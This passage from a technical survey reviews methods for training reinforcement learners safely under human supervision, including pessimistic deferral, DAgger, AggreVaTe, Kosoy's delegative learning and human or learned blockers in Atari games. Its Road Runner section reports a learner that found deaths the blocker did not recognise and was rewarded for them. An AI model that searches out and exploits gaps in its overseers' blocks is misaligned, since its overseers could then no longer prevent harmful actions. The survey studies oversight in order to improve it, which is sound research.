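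A learner this cautious would hardly ever try anything new, so it leaves exploration to the supervisor. At each step, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the supervisor's behavior, according to the probabilities it assigns them. It then calculates the reward the supervisor would collect if both models were right. It lets the supervisor choose the action if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy open to it has a worst-case value of zero.

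Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero over time and that the value of the learner's own policy ends up at least as high as the supervisor's. If the supervisor's policy kept looking much better, the learner would keep deferring. It would then see the results of the supervisor's actions, and the models it considers likely would come to predict those results correctly. The supervisor's policy would then stop looking bad in the worst case, and the learner would pick it or something at least as good.

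The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event that a program could detect within set limits on time and memory, if β is close enough to 1, the learner will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

For each event, the proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, every observation fits this model and the true one equally well, so the learner keeps considering it if β is high enough. The worst-case value of causing the event is then zero, so the learner does something else or defers to the supervisor.

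The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1%, and the doomed copy with a thousandth of that. To keep the chance of causing the event first below 1%, β must be 0.9999999 under the theorem. The learner must then guard against some extremely unlikely worlds. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which always assuming the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Letting the supervisor act for a while at the start would help, because the true model would gain probability before the learner takes over. The theorem also covers good events, so a learner that avoids unprecedented crashes will tend to avoid unprecedented shortcuts too.

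A pessimistic learner can still outperform its supervisor. In one example, the supervisor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, so it averages 0.75. Whatever the value of β, the learner in the long run picks heads more than half the time and therefore averages more than 0.75.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related learner, Mentee, which also leaves exploration to a supervisor but is not pessimistic when it acts by itself. The test took place on a grid of 100 squares with walls, rewards and traps. Entering a trap lost the learner 30 points at every step from then on. The supervisor was a program that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the supervisor in about 7% of steps and collected more reward than the supervisor did. It also did better than three asymptotically optimal learners, which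 explored until they fell into traps. A supervisor that moves at random is easy to beat, so the test mainly shows the value of leaving exploration to a supervisor that knows the dangers. Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, so Mentee could still walk into a trap when acting by itself if it generalised badly.

### Dangers the supervisor would not recognise

Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on a supervisor to step in before a critical failure. Some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated that a person would never carry them out, and they might not recognise the danger when a machine carries out those actions.

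Suppose a plant operator watches a learner open and close valves. Each move looks harmless, but the seventh bursts a pipe because of the six before it. The operator is safe to copy or hand control to, because they have never run the plant that way and nobody would. But they may not be good at blocking dangerous moves, since they would have to recognize the danger in a sequence they have never seen.

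Cohen and colleagues consider blocking the better method when people can recognise risky actions as they come up, because it interferes less with a learner that is otherwise doing well. Risky actions get harder to recognise as learners find stranger ways to do a task.

### How realistic the assumptions are

**A safe supervisor who is always available.** The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with the supervisor, so they give little protection if the supervisor is unsafe. A supervisor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 per decision has less than a 3% chance of avoiding it for an hour at ten decisions a second. A learner that was certain to cause a catastrophe in that hour would therefore still have a very low regret, less than 0.03. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a supervisor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better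 not to use AI for the task.

The supervisor must also answer each query before the learner acts, and must follow the same policy throughout, without getting tired or distracted. With one dimension and a million steps, the formula gives about 31,600 queries in 28 hours of driving, or one every three seconds on average. With ten dimensions, the learner would ask about more than half of its decisions, so supervising it would save little work compared with driving.

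**A usable measure of similarity.** The algorithms don't need to know L, but they must measure exactly how far a new situation is from the stored ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Comparing camera images pixel by pixel would not work, because a picture of an empty road and one with a child in the distance differ in only a few pixels but call for different actions. If the learner treats the second picture as familiar, there is no limit on how much harm its mistake could do.

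The pessimistic learner avoids this problem, but its models of the world must include the true world, and its models of the supervisor must include the supervisor's policy. It can meet the first condition by considering every world that a program could describe, but this requires an impossible amount of computation.

The 2024 algorithm is impractical to run when there are many candidate policies, because it updates a weight for each one. With a VC dimension of 10, situations described by a single number, and a million rounds, there could be up to about 10⁵⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues say the later algorithm is not ready for practical use either. Earlier work with finite lists of states or hypotheses, such as Vanessa Kosoy's theorem on delegation, avoids some of these difficulties but fits the real world less well.

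Cohen and Hutter say their learner is practical only with a very simple set of world-models. Their performance results also hold only in the limit, and they give no figure for how long the learner takes to match the supervisor or how often it asks for help before then. They note that nobody can give a general bound on regret in a world with traps without further assumptions.

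## Why the learner usually ends near the supervisor's level, and when it does not

Most of the guarantees above compare the learner with its supervisor. DAgger's bound, for example, limits how much worse the learner can be but doesn't prevent it from being better. Learners that only imitate still tend to stop close to the supervisor's level, because their training rewards them for matching the supervisor.

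### The argument for a ceiling

The argument has three premises:

1. The supervisor's actions are the only evidence the learner has about which actions are good.
2. Training rewards the learner for agreeing with those actions.
3. A learner that agrees perfectly with the supervisor earns exactly the supervisor's return.

If all three are true, successful training gives the learner the supervisor's return. A half-trained learner might score higher for a while if some of its departures from the supervisor happen to be improvements. But training treats every departure as an error, so it removes the improvements along with the mistakes.

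Suppose a driver makes the same trip every day by one of three roads. A shortcut along a narrow lane is worth 10 points, and the main road is worth 6. The third road crosses a closed bridge and is worth −1000, because the car would end up in the river. The driver takes the shortcut on 30% of days and the main road on the other 70%, and never takes the bridge, so the average is 7.2 points per trip.

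A learner that copies these percentages also averages 7.2. But many learners always choose the same action in the same situation, so they can't copy a mix. Such a learner matches the driver most often by always taking the main road, which gives it a return of 6. It matches the driver's choice on 70% of days, while a learner that copies the mix matches it on only 58% (0.3² + 0.7²). Scoring learners by how often they match the driver therefore favors the one with the lower return.

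Now suppose the driver takes the short cut on 70% of days and the main road on 30%, for an average reward of 8.8. A learner that copies this mix also averages 8.8, but one that always copies the driver's most frequent choice averages 10. It beats its supervisor without seeing a reward, because it leaves out the driver's occasional poor choices. Some chess models, described later, outplay the people whose games they trained on. This works only where the driver's usual choice is a good one, because the learner will repeat that choice every time even if it is a mistake.

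The results change if the learner can also see how many points each trip earns:

| How the car learns | Driver takes the short cut on 30% of days | Driver takes the short cut on 70% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the driver's mix | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Copies the driver's most frequent choice | 6 | 10 |
| Uses the reward, but only takes roads it has seen the driver take | 10 | 10 |
| Uses the reward, but the driver blocks the short cut | 6 | 6 |

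In the third row, the learner never has to try the bridge to find out about it, but it does have to wait until the driver takes the short cut. A driver who takes it on 30% of days will almost certainly do so within two weeks. If the driver took it on only 1% of days, the learner would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Where a learner can gain on its supervisor

The *performance difference lemma* gives the exact difference between the returns of two policies. It comes from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), and *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a short proof.

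Let V(s) be the return the supervisor can expect from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if someone takes action a in state s and the supervisor makes every later decision. The *advantage* of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse it is than what the supervisor does there on average. The lemma is then

return(learner) − return(supervisor) = expected sum of A(s, a) over all the steps of the learner's run.

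With discounting, the advantage at step t counts γᵗ times as much.

The proof starts with a run in which the supervisor makes every decision, then replaces the supervisor's decisions with the learner's one at a time, as in DAgger's proof. Each replacement changes the expected return by the advantage of the learner's decision in whatever state the learner has reached. The lemma adds up the exact changes, whereas DAgger's proof only bounds the size of each one.

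Relative to the driver who averages 7.2, the short cut has an advantage of 2.8, the main road −1.2 and the bridge −1007.2. The driver takes the short cut 30% of the time and the main road 70%, so the driver's average advantage is 0.3 × 2.8 − 0.7 × 1.2 = 0. A perfect copy of the driver also has an average advantage of zero, which is the third premise of the ceiling argument.

A learner can therefore beat its supervisor only if it sometimes takes better actions than the supervisor would, and the gains outweigh its mistakes. Suppose that over 1,000 decisions, ten of a learner's actions each score 2 points more than the supervisor's would have, one scores 15 points less, and the rest score the same. The learner finishes 5 points ahead, but a second mistake of the same size would put it 10 points behind.

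The advantages that count are those in the states the learner reaches, so distribution shift matters here too. Kakade and Langford note that a complete switch to a new policy is guaranteed to help only if the new policy chooses better actions in every state. Their method instead mixes in a small share of the new policy at a time. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, returns are scaled to the same range, γ is 0.9, and the new policy has an average advantage of 0.1 in the states the old one visits. Their formula then gives a share of 0.25%, with a guaranteed improvement of only 0.00125.

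### Learning from the supervisor's future costs

Agreement is a poor measure when some mistakes are far worse than others. A learner that crosses the closed bridge on 1% of days and otherwise copies the driver's mix is nearly a perfect copy, but its average is about −2.9.

AggreVaTe, the algorithm in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, drops the second premise. It trains the learner to choose actions that lead to low costs later, whether or not the supervisor would have chosen them:

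1. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment.
2. It tries some action.
3. The supervisor takes over and finishes the run, and the program records the total cost from the trial action onwards.
4. The program adds the state, the action and the cost to a dataset that keeps all the earlier entries.
5. A new policy trains on the whole dataset to pick the action with the lowest expected cost, and the process starts again.

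In the first round, the supervisor drives before the trial action as well.

Ross and Bagnell explain the purpose of AggreVaTe with a car that learns to drive near the edge of a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Suppose the expert steers straight ahead once the car has gone over the edge. A policy that drives off the cliff at once can then match the expert very easily, so DAgger may learn it. AggreVaTe records the cost of the fall, so it learns to avoid the edge.

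The supervisor's costs can also mislead a learner that drives less well than the supervisor. In another example from the same paper, two roads lead to the same place. The shorter one is very narrow, with a cliff on either side, and the longer one is safe. The expert drives the narrow road without trouble, but no policy that the learner's network can represent will stay on it. If the expert's cost is 10 on the narrow road and 20 on the long one, AggreVaTe prefers the narrow road, because each recorded cost assumes that the expert drives the rest of the way. The learner eventually falls off, although it could have driven the longer road safely.

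AggreVaTe also takes a lot of the supervisor's time. The supervisor may have to finish a whole run to give the cost of one action, whereas DAgger gets a label for every step of a run. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable and using AggreVaTe only to refine it.

AggreVaTe doesn't make training safe, either. If the trial action is a turn onto the closed bridge, the supervisor takes over after the car has started to fall. The supervisor can instead provide the cost estimate directly, and Ross and Bagnell expect that even a crude estimate, such as a very high cost for driving off a cliff, may improve the policy.

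### One step of improvement

By the lemma, a learner that always picks the action with the highest advantage does at least as well as the supervisor. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) describes this as one step of policy improvement. But *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) points out that methods like AggreVaTe generally can't go beyond this one step.

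Suppose the main road ends at a second junction, where the driver always turns into a slow street, so the main road is worth only 6. If the driver turned onto a fast road there, the trip would be worth 15. AggreVaTe assumes that the driver makes every decision after the first junction, so it values the short cut at 10 and the main road at 6. The learner therefore takes the short cut and gets 10. It never reaches the second junction, even though it may have learned that the fast road is better there.

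To get to 15, the learner has to value the main road by what it would itself do at the second junction. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, do this with an algorithm called LOLS. As in AggreVaTe, the learner works up to some point in the task and tries the available actions. After each action, either the teacher or the learner, chosen at random, completes the task. The teacher's runs are useful when the teacher is good, and the learner's own runs let it improve on a bad teacher.

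Chang and colleagues prove a limit on a weighted sum of how much worse the learner is than the teacher and how much the learner could still gain by changing single decisions. If training goes well, this sum is small. The learner is then either about as good as the teacher, with little to gain from changing any one decision, or already much better than the teacher.

A policy that no single change can improve is *locally optimal*, but it may still be far from the best. Suppose the learner takes the short cut and would, like the driver, take the slow street if it reached the second junction. Changing only the first decision lowers its score from 10 to 6, and changing only the second makes no difference. The learner scores 15 only if it changes both.

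Even a locally optimal policy can take a very long time to find. Chang and colleagues construct tasks with T two-way decisions in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of 2ᵀ updates, or about a billion for 30 decisions.

They tested LOLS on parsing, in which a program reads a sentence and links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Three programs served as teachers. One always led to the best result still possible, one made the right choice only when it was obvious, and one chose arbitrarily among the legal actions. The results below are the percentages of words that the learner linked correctly when it did the first part of each training run itself:

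| Teacher | Teacher completes each run | Teacher or learner, at random (LOLS) | Learner completes each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Right only when obvious | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

LOLS did 13.6 percentage points better than learning from the teacher's results alone when the teacher was arbitrary, but no better when the teacher was optimal. The learner could improve on the arbitrary teacher because the training data contained the correct parse of every sentence, so the program could score any attempt. This contradicts the first premise, that the supervisor's actions are the only evidence about what is good. A bad parse also does no harm, so the learner could safely try anything.

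### Imitating first and using reward afterwards

Cheng and colleagues note that LOLS isn't certain to beat its supervisor on average and that it needs to restart the task from chosen states, which is often impractical. Their alternative, LOKI, imitates the supervisor for a limited number of rounds and then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning. It picks the switching round at random within a set range, with later rounds more likely. Imitation improves the policy on average but not in every round, so a fixed switching round might be a bad one.

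"Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement" proves that LOKI does nearly as well as reinforcement learning that starts from the supervisor's own policy. It also tests LOKI in simulation on five tasks, including balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm to a target and making two-legged robots walk. The supervisor in each task was a network whose own reinforcement learning had been stopped partway.

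On one of the walking tasks, a learner that only imitated reached the supervisor's level in about 15 rounds, while reinforcement learning had taken 100 rounds to produce that supervisor. The imitator never surpassed the supervisor on any of the tasks. LOKI learned about as fast at the start, kept improving after it switched from imitation to reinforcement learning, and eventually matched reinforcement learning that started from the supervisor's policy. Since both learners used the same supervisor, this is good evidence that the ceiling came from the imitation objective rather than the network or the task.

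Two other methods in the comparison used an estimate of the supervisor's future return. They beat the supervisor on the pendulum and the robot arm, but did worse than plain reinforcement learning on the hopping and walking tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the worse results to the estimate, which was based only on states the supervisor had visited and was unreliable elsewhere.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) applies similar ideas to language models. It replaces the random mixing in LOLS with a single switch from imitation to reinforcement learning, partly because the mixing causes theoretical problems.

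After the switch, nobody is supervising, so a real car would again have to learn about dangers by trial and error.

### Several supervisors, or one who improves

The third premise assumes one supervisor with one level of skill. Suppose two people teach the car. The first scores 10 on motorways and 4 in town, and the second scores 6 and 9. On a trip with both kinds of road, the second driver, who is better overall, scores 15, but a learner that copies the first on motorways and the second in town scores 19. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) argues against imitating only the best of several experts, since a weaker one may still be better in particular states.

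To combine several supervisors, the learner has to know which one is better in each state, and it can't tell this from their actions alone. Combining them also gains nothing if one supervisor is best in every state, because the learner then just copies that one. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* therefore adds an improvement step. In each state, the learner takes the best supervisor's expected return as its baseline and picks the action with the largest expected gain over it.

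A single supervisor may also improve during training, as when a person is still learning to operate a robot by remote control. *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2019) compares the learner with the best policy it could have learned from the supervisor's final answers, even though many of the answers it received were worse. It includes a proof that the extra regret depends on how quickly the supervisor's answers settle. If they settle, the early bad answers matter less and less on average.

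If the driver in the example took the short cut 30% of the time at first and 100% of the time by the end, the ceiling would rise from 7.2 to 10. It would still be a ceiling because Balakrishna and colleagues measure regret by disagreement with the supervisor, not by reward.

### An advisor who is only sometimes right

LOLS and LOKI outperform a poor supervisor by trying actions for themselves, but neither protects against catastrophe in the process. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves that a learner can approach the best possible return and still be likely to avoid traps, even if its supervisor does the task badly.

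In each round, the learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the supervisor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, takes an action, and the learner sees both the action and the state that follows. The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- They never enter a trap, meaning that they never take an action that lowers the best return still possible in the long run.
- They take a best action with a probability greater than some ε, which can be small.

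Kosoy calls such an advisor *ε-sane*. The driver who averages 7.2 meets both conditions for any ε below 0.3. Taking the main road isn't a trap, because the short cut is still available the next day. Even a driver who takes the short cut on just over 1% of days, and so averages about 6.04, meets them with ε = 0.01. With either driver as the advisor, the learner's average approaches 10 as the horizon gets longer.

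The gain can be much larger when a task has many decisions. If a driver makes the best choice with probability 0.3 at each of 20 junctions, independently, they make all 20 best choices on about one trip in 29 billion. Nobody would ever record such a trip, but the learner can put it together from choices recorded on different trips.

The learner starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each one describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm is:

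1. Give every hypothesis the same probability.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities, and follow the best policy for it for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action in this state under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
4. After each round, update the probabilities, and drop any hypothesis that falls below a small threshold η.
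5. When the fixed number of rounds is over, go back to step 2.

If the hypothesis the learner is following drops off the list early, the learner takes any action that passes the check until step 5, and delegates when no action passes.

The check in step 3 protects the learner because the advisor never enters traps, so any action the advisor might take is safe. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the learner takes only such actions. If the learner drops the true hypothesis, it may enter a trap. The chance that it ever drops the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), which is 9% for ten hypotheses and a threshold of 1%.

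The learner also delegates less over time. When it delegates because a planned action failed the check, the remaining hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor would ever take that action, so watching the advisor helps to rule some of them out. Kosoy shows that each delegation provides, on average, an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. The learner's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε).

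To state the theorem, let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future rounds that matter to the learner. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, as a share of the highest possible return. For H above a certain size, this regret is less than

C × [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + k) · (t + 1) / H]^(1/4),

where k is the number of actions, t measures how much a mistake that isn't a trap can cost, and C is a constant. The number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4), except with a probability that shrinks as H grows. If H is 10,000 times as large, the bound on regret is ten times smaller, and the learner delegates only about ten times as often in total.

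This is a much stronger result than a guarantee relative to the supervisor, but it relies on several demanding assumptions:

- The learner knows the reward for every state from the start.
- The numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are all finite.
- One of the hypotheses is true, and the advisor is ε-sane under every one of them.
- The designer fixes H beforehand, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

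The bound also gives no information unless H is very large. With three actions, ε = 0.3, and the lowest possible values for the unknown terms (t = 0 and C = 1), H must be about 15 million for ten hypotheses, which is 17 days of driving at ten decisions a second. For a hundred hypotheses, H must be about 29 trillion, or 92,000 years of driving.

People also don't meet the first condition on the advisor, since even a careful driver occasionally does something that could end in disaster. The check in step 3 is sensitive to such lapses. If the driver once runs a red light by mistake and nothing happens, this rules out every hypothesis under which the driver never runs that light, so the learner treats running it as safe.

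### Limits on imitation, permission and evaluation

A reward removes the limit of imitation, but the supervisor can still hold the learner back by restricting what it may do. A driver may take the narrow lane on some days and still not trust the car to do it. If the driver blocks the short cut, the learner gets at most 6 points, however much it learns about the scoring.

This limit depends on how well the supervisor recognises danger, not on how well they drive. Suppose there is a fourth road worth 50 that the driver has never taken. A driver who blocks only the closed bridge leaves this road open for the learner to find. Kosoy's learner would not take this road, because it only takes actions the advisor might take. Her theorem would not apply either, since the advisor never takes the best action. A supervisor who blocks only what looks dangerous can therefore allow a higher return, but has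 to judge actions they have never tried.

When the reward depends on a person's judgement, that judgement also limits what the learner achieves. A program can measure how long a trip takes, but for many tasks a person has to rate the result. If the driver finds the lane bumpy and rates the short cut at 5, the learner prefers the main road and gets 6, even though nobody has blocked the short cut. Ratings that are too high are more dangerous. Someone who sees only the start of the trip might rate the bridge at 12 because it looks like the fastest way, and a learner that trusts this rating will drive into the river unless somebody blocks it.

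The limit on evaluation can be far above the supervisor's own return, because people can often recognise a good result they couldn't have produced. A passenger who can't drive can still tell whether the car arrived on time and undamaged.

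## Game experiments on training without disasters

In a video game, researchers can let an unsupervised learner crash ten thousand times and compare it with a supervised one, which nobody could do with real cars. But games are much simpler than roads, and researchers can slow a game down until a person has time to check every move.

### DAgger in two video games

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person labelled each game image with the correct joystick position, a number from −1 to 1. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

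A behaviour clone did not improve with more recorded laps, because the person's laps were all very similar. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. At five images a second, 15 laps is about 50 minutes of driving, and the early policies could still fall during those laps.

In Super Mario Bros., the supervisor was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and calculate the exact result of each move. It labelled each moment with the buttons to press. A clone trained on recordings of the planner's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and its recordings did not show what to do right next to it. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but the planner then labelled those positions.

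After 20 rounds, DAgger's learner covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. When the program also chose half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, the average rose slightly, to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the program freed Mario from obstacles and so produced more varied data. They measured distance, not deaths, so the averages do not distinguish falls into gaps from runs where Mario ran out of time.

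### Blocking by a person, then by a program

Saunders and colleagues had a harder aim, which was to train a learner to play well without a single catastrophe along the way. No outcome in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they declared one in each of three games. Training then went like this:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game and blocks catastrophic actions. Two of the researchers did this themselves.
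2. The game pauses while an image classifier, the *learned blocker*, trains on the person's decisions. The researchers set it to block anything suspicious, and can relax it until the learner is able to make progress.
3. The blocker takes over for good, and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | No supervision | Person, then learned blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
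| Pong | Paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Player shoots their own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Player dies on the first level | More than 10,000 catastrophes (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

In Road Runner, the supervised learner still died about once in 10,000 frames, compared with once in 200 without supervision.

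The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues used it with other learners, including one previously trained on a version of the game that rewarded entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because there are more ways to die and because dying can raise the score. A learner that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. The learner then found a way of dying that the blocker did not recognise, probably because it differed from the blocker's training examples. The extra points reinforced this behaviour, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without supervision.

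If a forbidden action earns reward, trial and error is in effect a search for forbidden actions that the blocker fails to stop. The blocker therefore has to work on actions the learner finds later, and a low error rate on the actions the person saw at the start is not enough.

After this failure, Saunders and colleagues went through the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They therefore got the final Road Runner result by fixing the blocker after many deaths, which would be too late if the deaths were real.

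### Why a penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained a comparison learner. A person blocked its catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards it only received a large penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was bigger than the most it could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worth the cost. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large.)

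The comparison learner caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised one, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games. It also scored much worse than the learner with the blocker.

Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause in Pong by counting how often the learner with the blocker still tried to enter the forbidden zone after it had mastered the game. Normally it made 0.012 attempts per game, or about one in every 80 games. To test whether this was because the learner picks its actions partly at random, they made it always take its most probable action, and the rate rose to 0.079. When they instead stopped it from learning any further, the rate fell to 0.003, and with both changes it was zero.

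This suggests that the main cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses something it had learned as it trains on other things. Once the learner stays out of the zone, it receives no more penalties there, but updates from the rest of the game keep changing the same network, so its estimate of how bad the zone is can drift. In the Pong learner, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, the learner soon tries the action again, and the new penalty corrects its estimate. A permanent blocker stops the action but still gives the penalty, so the estimate is corrected without a catastrophe.

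Saunders and colleagues ran this test only in Pong, so forgetting may not explain the other two games. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar behaviour in a learner crossing slippery grids with hazards such as lava. Without protection, the learner eventually reached a reasonable score but kept breaking the safety rules throughout training. With a *shield*, a program that calculates the risk of each action from a model of the grid and removes the risky ones, it broke them only a few times. No person was involved, and the method needs an accurate model of the dangers, which is available for a grid but not for a busy street.

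### How long a person has to watch

The blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the person has to wait for the learner to attempt them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to check one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person checks for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplied together, these give 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

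Both ρ and N were unusually low because a new learner often enters the forbidden zone and the zone is easy to recognise. After about 200,000 frames, the learner had mostly stopped trying to enter it, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the learner had tried that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour shifts. Training a blocker therefore takes much more human time when the learner rarely does anything dangerous.

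Dangers that appear late in a task also take a long time to label. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues thought learners of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. They estimated that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds a frame, watching 100 million frames would take about two and a half years.

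Checking speed is another limit. If a person takes 0.8 seconds to check one decision, a car that makes ten decisions a second would need eight people checking at once, and 1,000 such cars would need 8,000. A blocker that worked for all the cars would avoid this, but somebody would first have to collect enough examples to train it.

Saunders and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the person's work. A learner that seeks out catastrophes early would lower ρ, as long as the person blocks them all. The person could also take a break while the learner is in familiar situations. But the program that decides when to call the person back must not miss any new danger, so it has to be as reliable as the blocker.

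### Supervisors who need no skill at the game

The learner got its reward from the game, and the supervisors only made last-moment corrections, so their playing skill did not limit its score. Blocking can still limit the score by ruling out good tactics. In Space Invaders, for example, a player can shoot a narrow slit through the barriers and attack from behind it, but the blocker prevents this. The learner did not appear to use the tactic anyway, so its score did not suffer, though blocking might have lowered a stronger player's score.

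Supervision would have been much harder if every lost point in Pong had counted as a catastrophe. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, it is often too late to save the point, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. To block that error, a person would have to know a lot about the game. The three experiments do not test this kind of supervision.

### Reducing the number of dangerous trials

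Later researchers tried to train the blocker with fewer examples. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in two small grid worlds, one with fire and one with an island surrounded by water. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, and then a learned blocker took over. Meanwhile, the learner built a model that predicts the result of each move and used it to plan. The learner's successful runs then served as the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning.

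The table shows how many catastrophes each version caused during training:

| Method | Grid with fire | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Learned model first, no blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Learned model first, with a blocker | 7 | 22 |

The combination worked best, but it did not eliminate catastrophes. On the island, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps from the planning learner had caught every dangerous action in a separate test, yet the learner still ended up in the water 22 times. Prakash and colleagues deliberately limited the blocker's training to make the methods easier to compare. They note that a blocker can fail in states the learner had not reached while the person was watching.

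A perfect test score is weak evidence unless the test is large. If a blocker stops all 100 dangerous actions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that later actions resemble those in the test, which was not true in Road Runner.

An emergency stop requires less of the supervisor than a block does, because the supervisor doesn't have to supply a safe action. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019), a run ends, with no further reward, as soon as the learner leaves a permitted set of states. A person can trigger the stop, or a program can infer the permitted set from recordings of an expert.

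If the set includes every state the expert ever visits, the best policy that stays inside it does at least as well as the expert. This is because the expert's own policy never triggers the stop, so the learner could always choose that policy. If the set leaves out some states that the expert occasionally visits, the possible loss compared with the expert is at most

H × (the sum, over the excluded states, of the chance that the expert visits each one during a run),

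where H is the number of steps and each step earns at most 1. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the set excludes 50 states, each of which the expert visits in one run out of 10,000. The sum is 0.005, so the loss is at most 5 points out of a possible 1,000.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on a slippery frozen lake with holes, where a step left is equally likely to move the character left, up or down. They turned the half of the states that an optimal policy was least likely to visit into stops. The learner improved much faster, and its final score was only slightly lower. Ten recorded runs were enough to build good stops, and stops built from poor experts' runs also worked well.

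In a simulated running task, learners that were stopped when they left a permitted set of states ended up performing better than learners without stops, many of which had flipped onto their backs and scooted along. In all these tests, trained or optimal policies defined the stops, and no human intervened. The main aim was faster learning rather than safety. A stop comes after the learner has left the permitted set, so it prevents harm only if the states just outside the set are still harmless.

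*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learner with a poor guide in a game set on a frozen lake. The expert is a program that follows the shortest path past the holes but ignores the slippery ice, and it never reaches the goal. The learner keeps the expert's route but learns to steer clear of the holes, and it reaches the goal in 98.5% of runs. Another learner, which first cloned the expert and then used reinforcement learning, never reached the goal. Falling into a hole only ends the run, so the learner could safely find out where the expert went wrong. If falls caused real harm, it would have needed a supervisor who could see the holes.

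### Judging accidents that never happened

Another approach moves the dangerous trials into a simulator that a network learns from recordings. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested a method of this kind, ReQueST, in a 3D world where the learner has to eat three apples without falling off a cliff:

1. People explore the world and try to stay safe. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each, or 160 hours in total.
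2. A network learns from their recordings to predict the images that will follow any sequence of actions.
3. The network generates imaginary clips, some of them dangerous. A person draws a curve over each clip to show how good or bad each moment is. This took ten hours.
4. A second network learns to predict these ratings. The method then looks for action sequences that it rates very high or very low, and the person rates those too, which exposes mistakes in the ratings.
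5. In the real task, the learner imagines 128 random sequences of actions, carries out the first half of the one with the highest predicted rating, and plans again.

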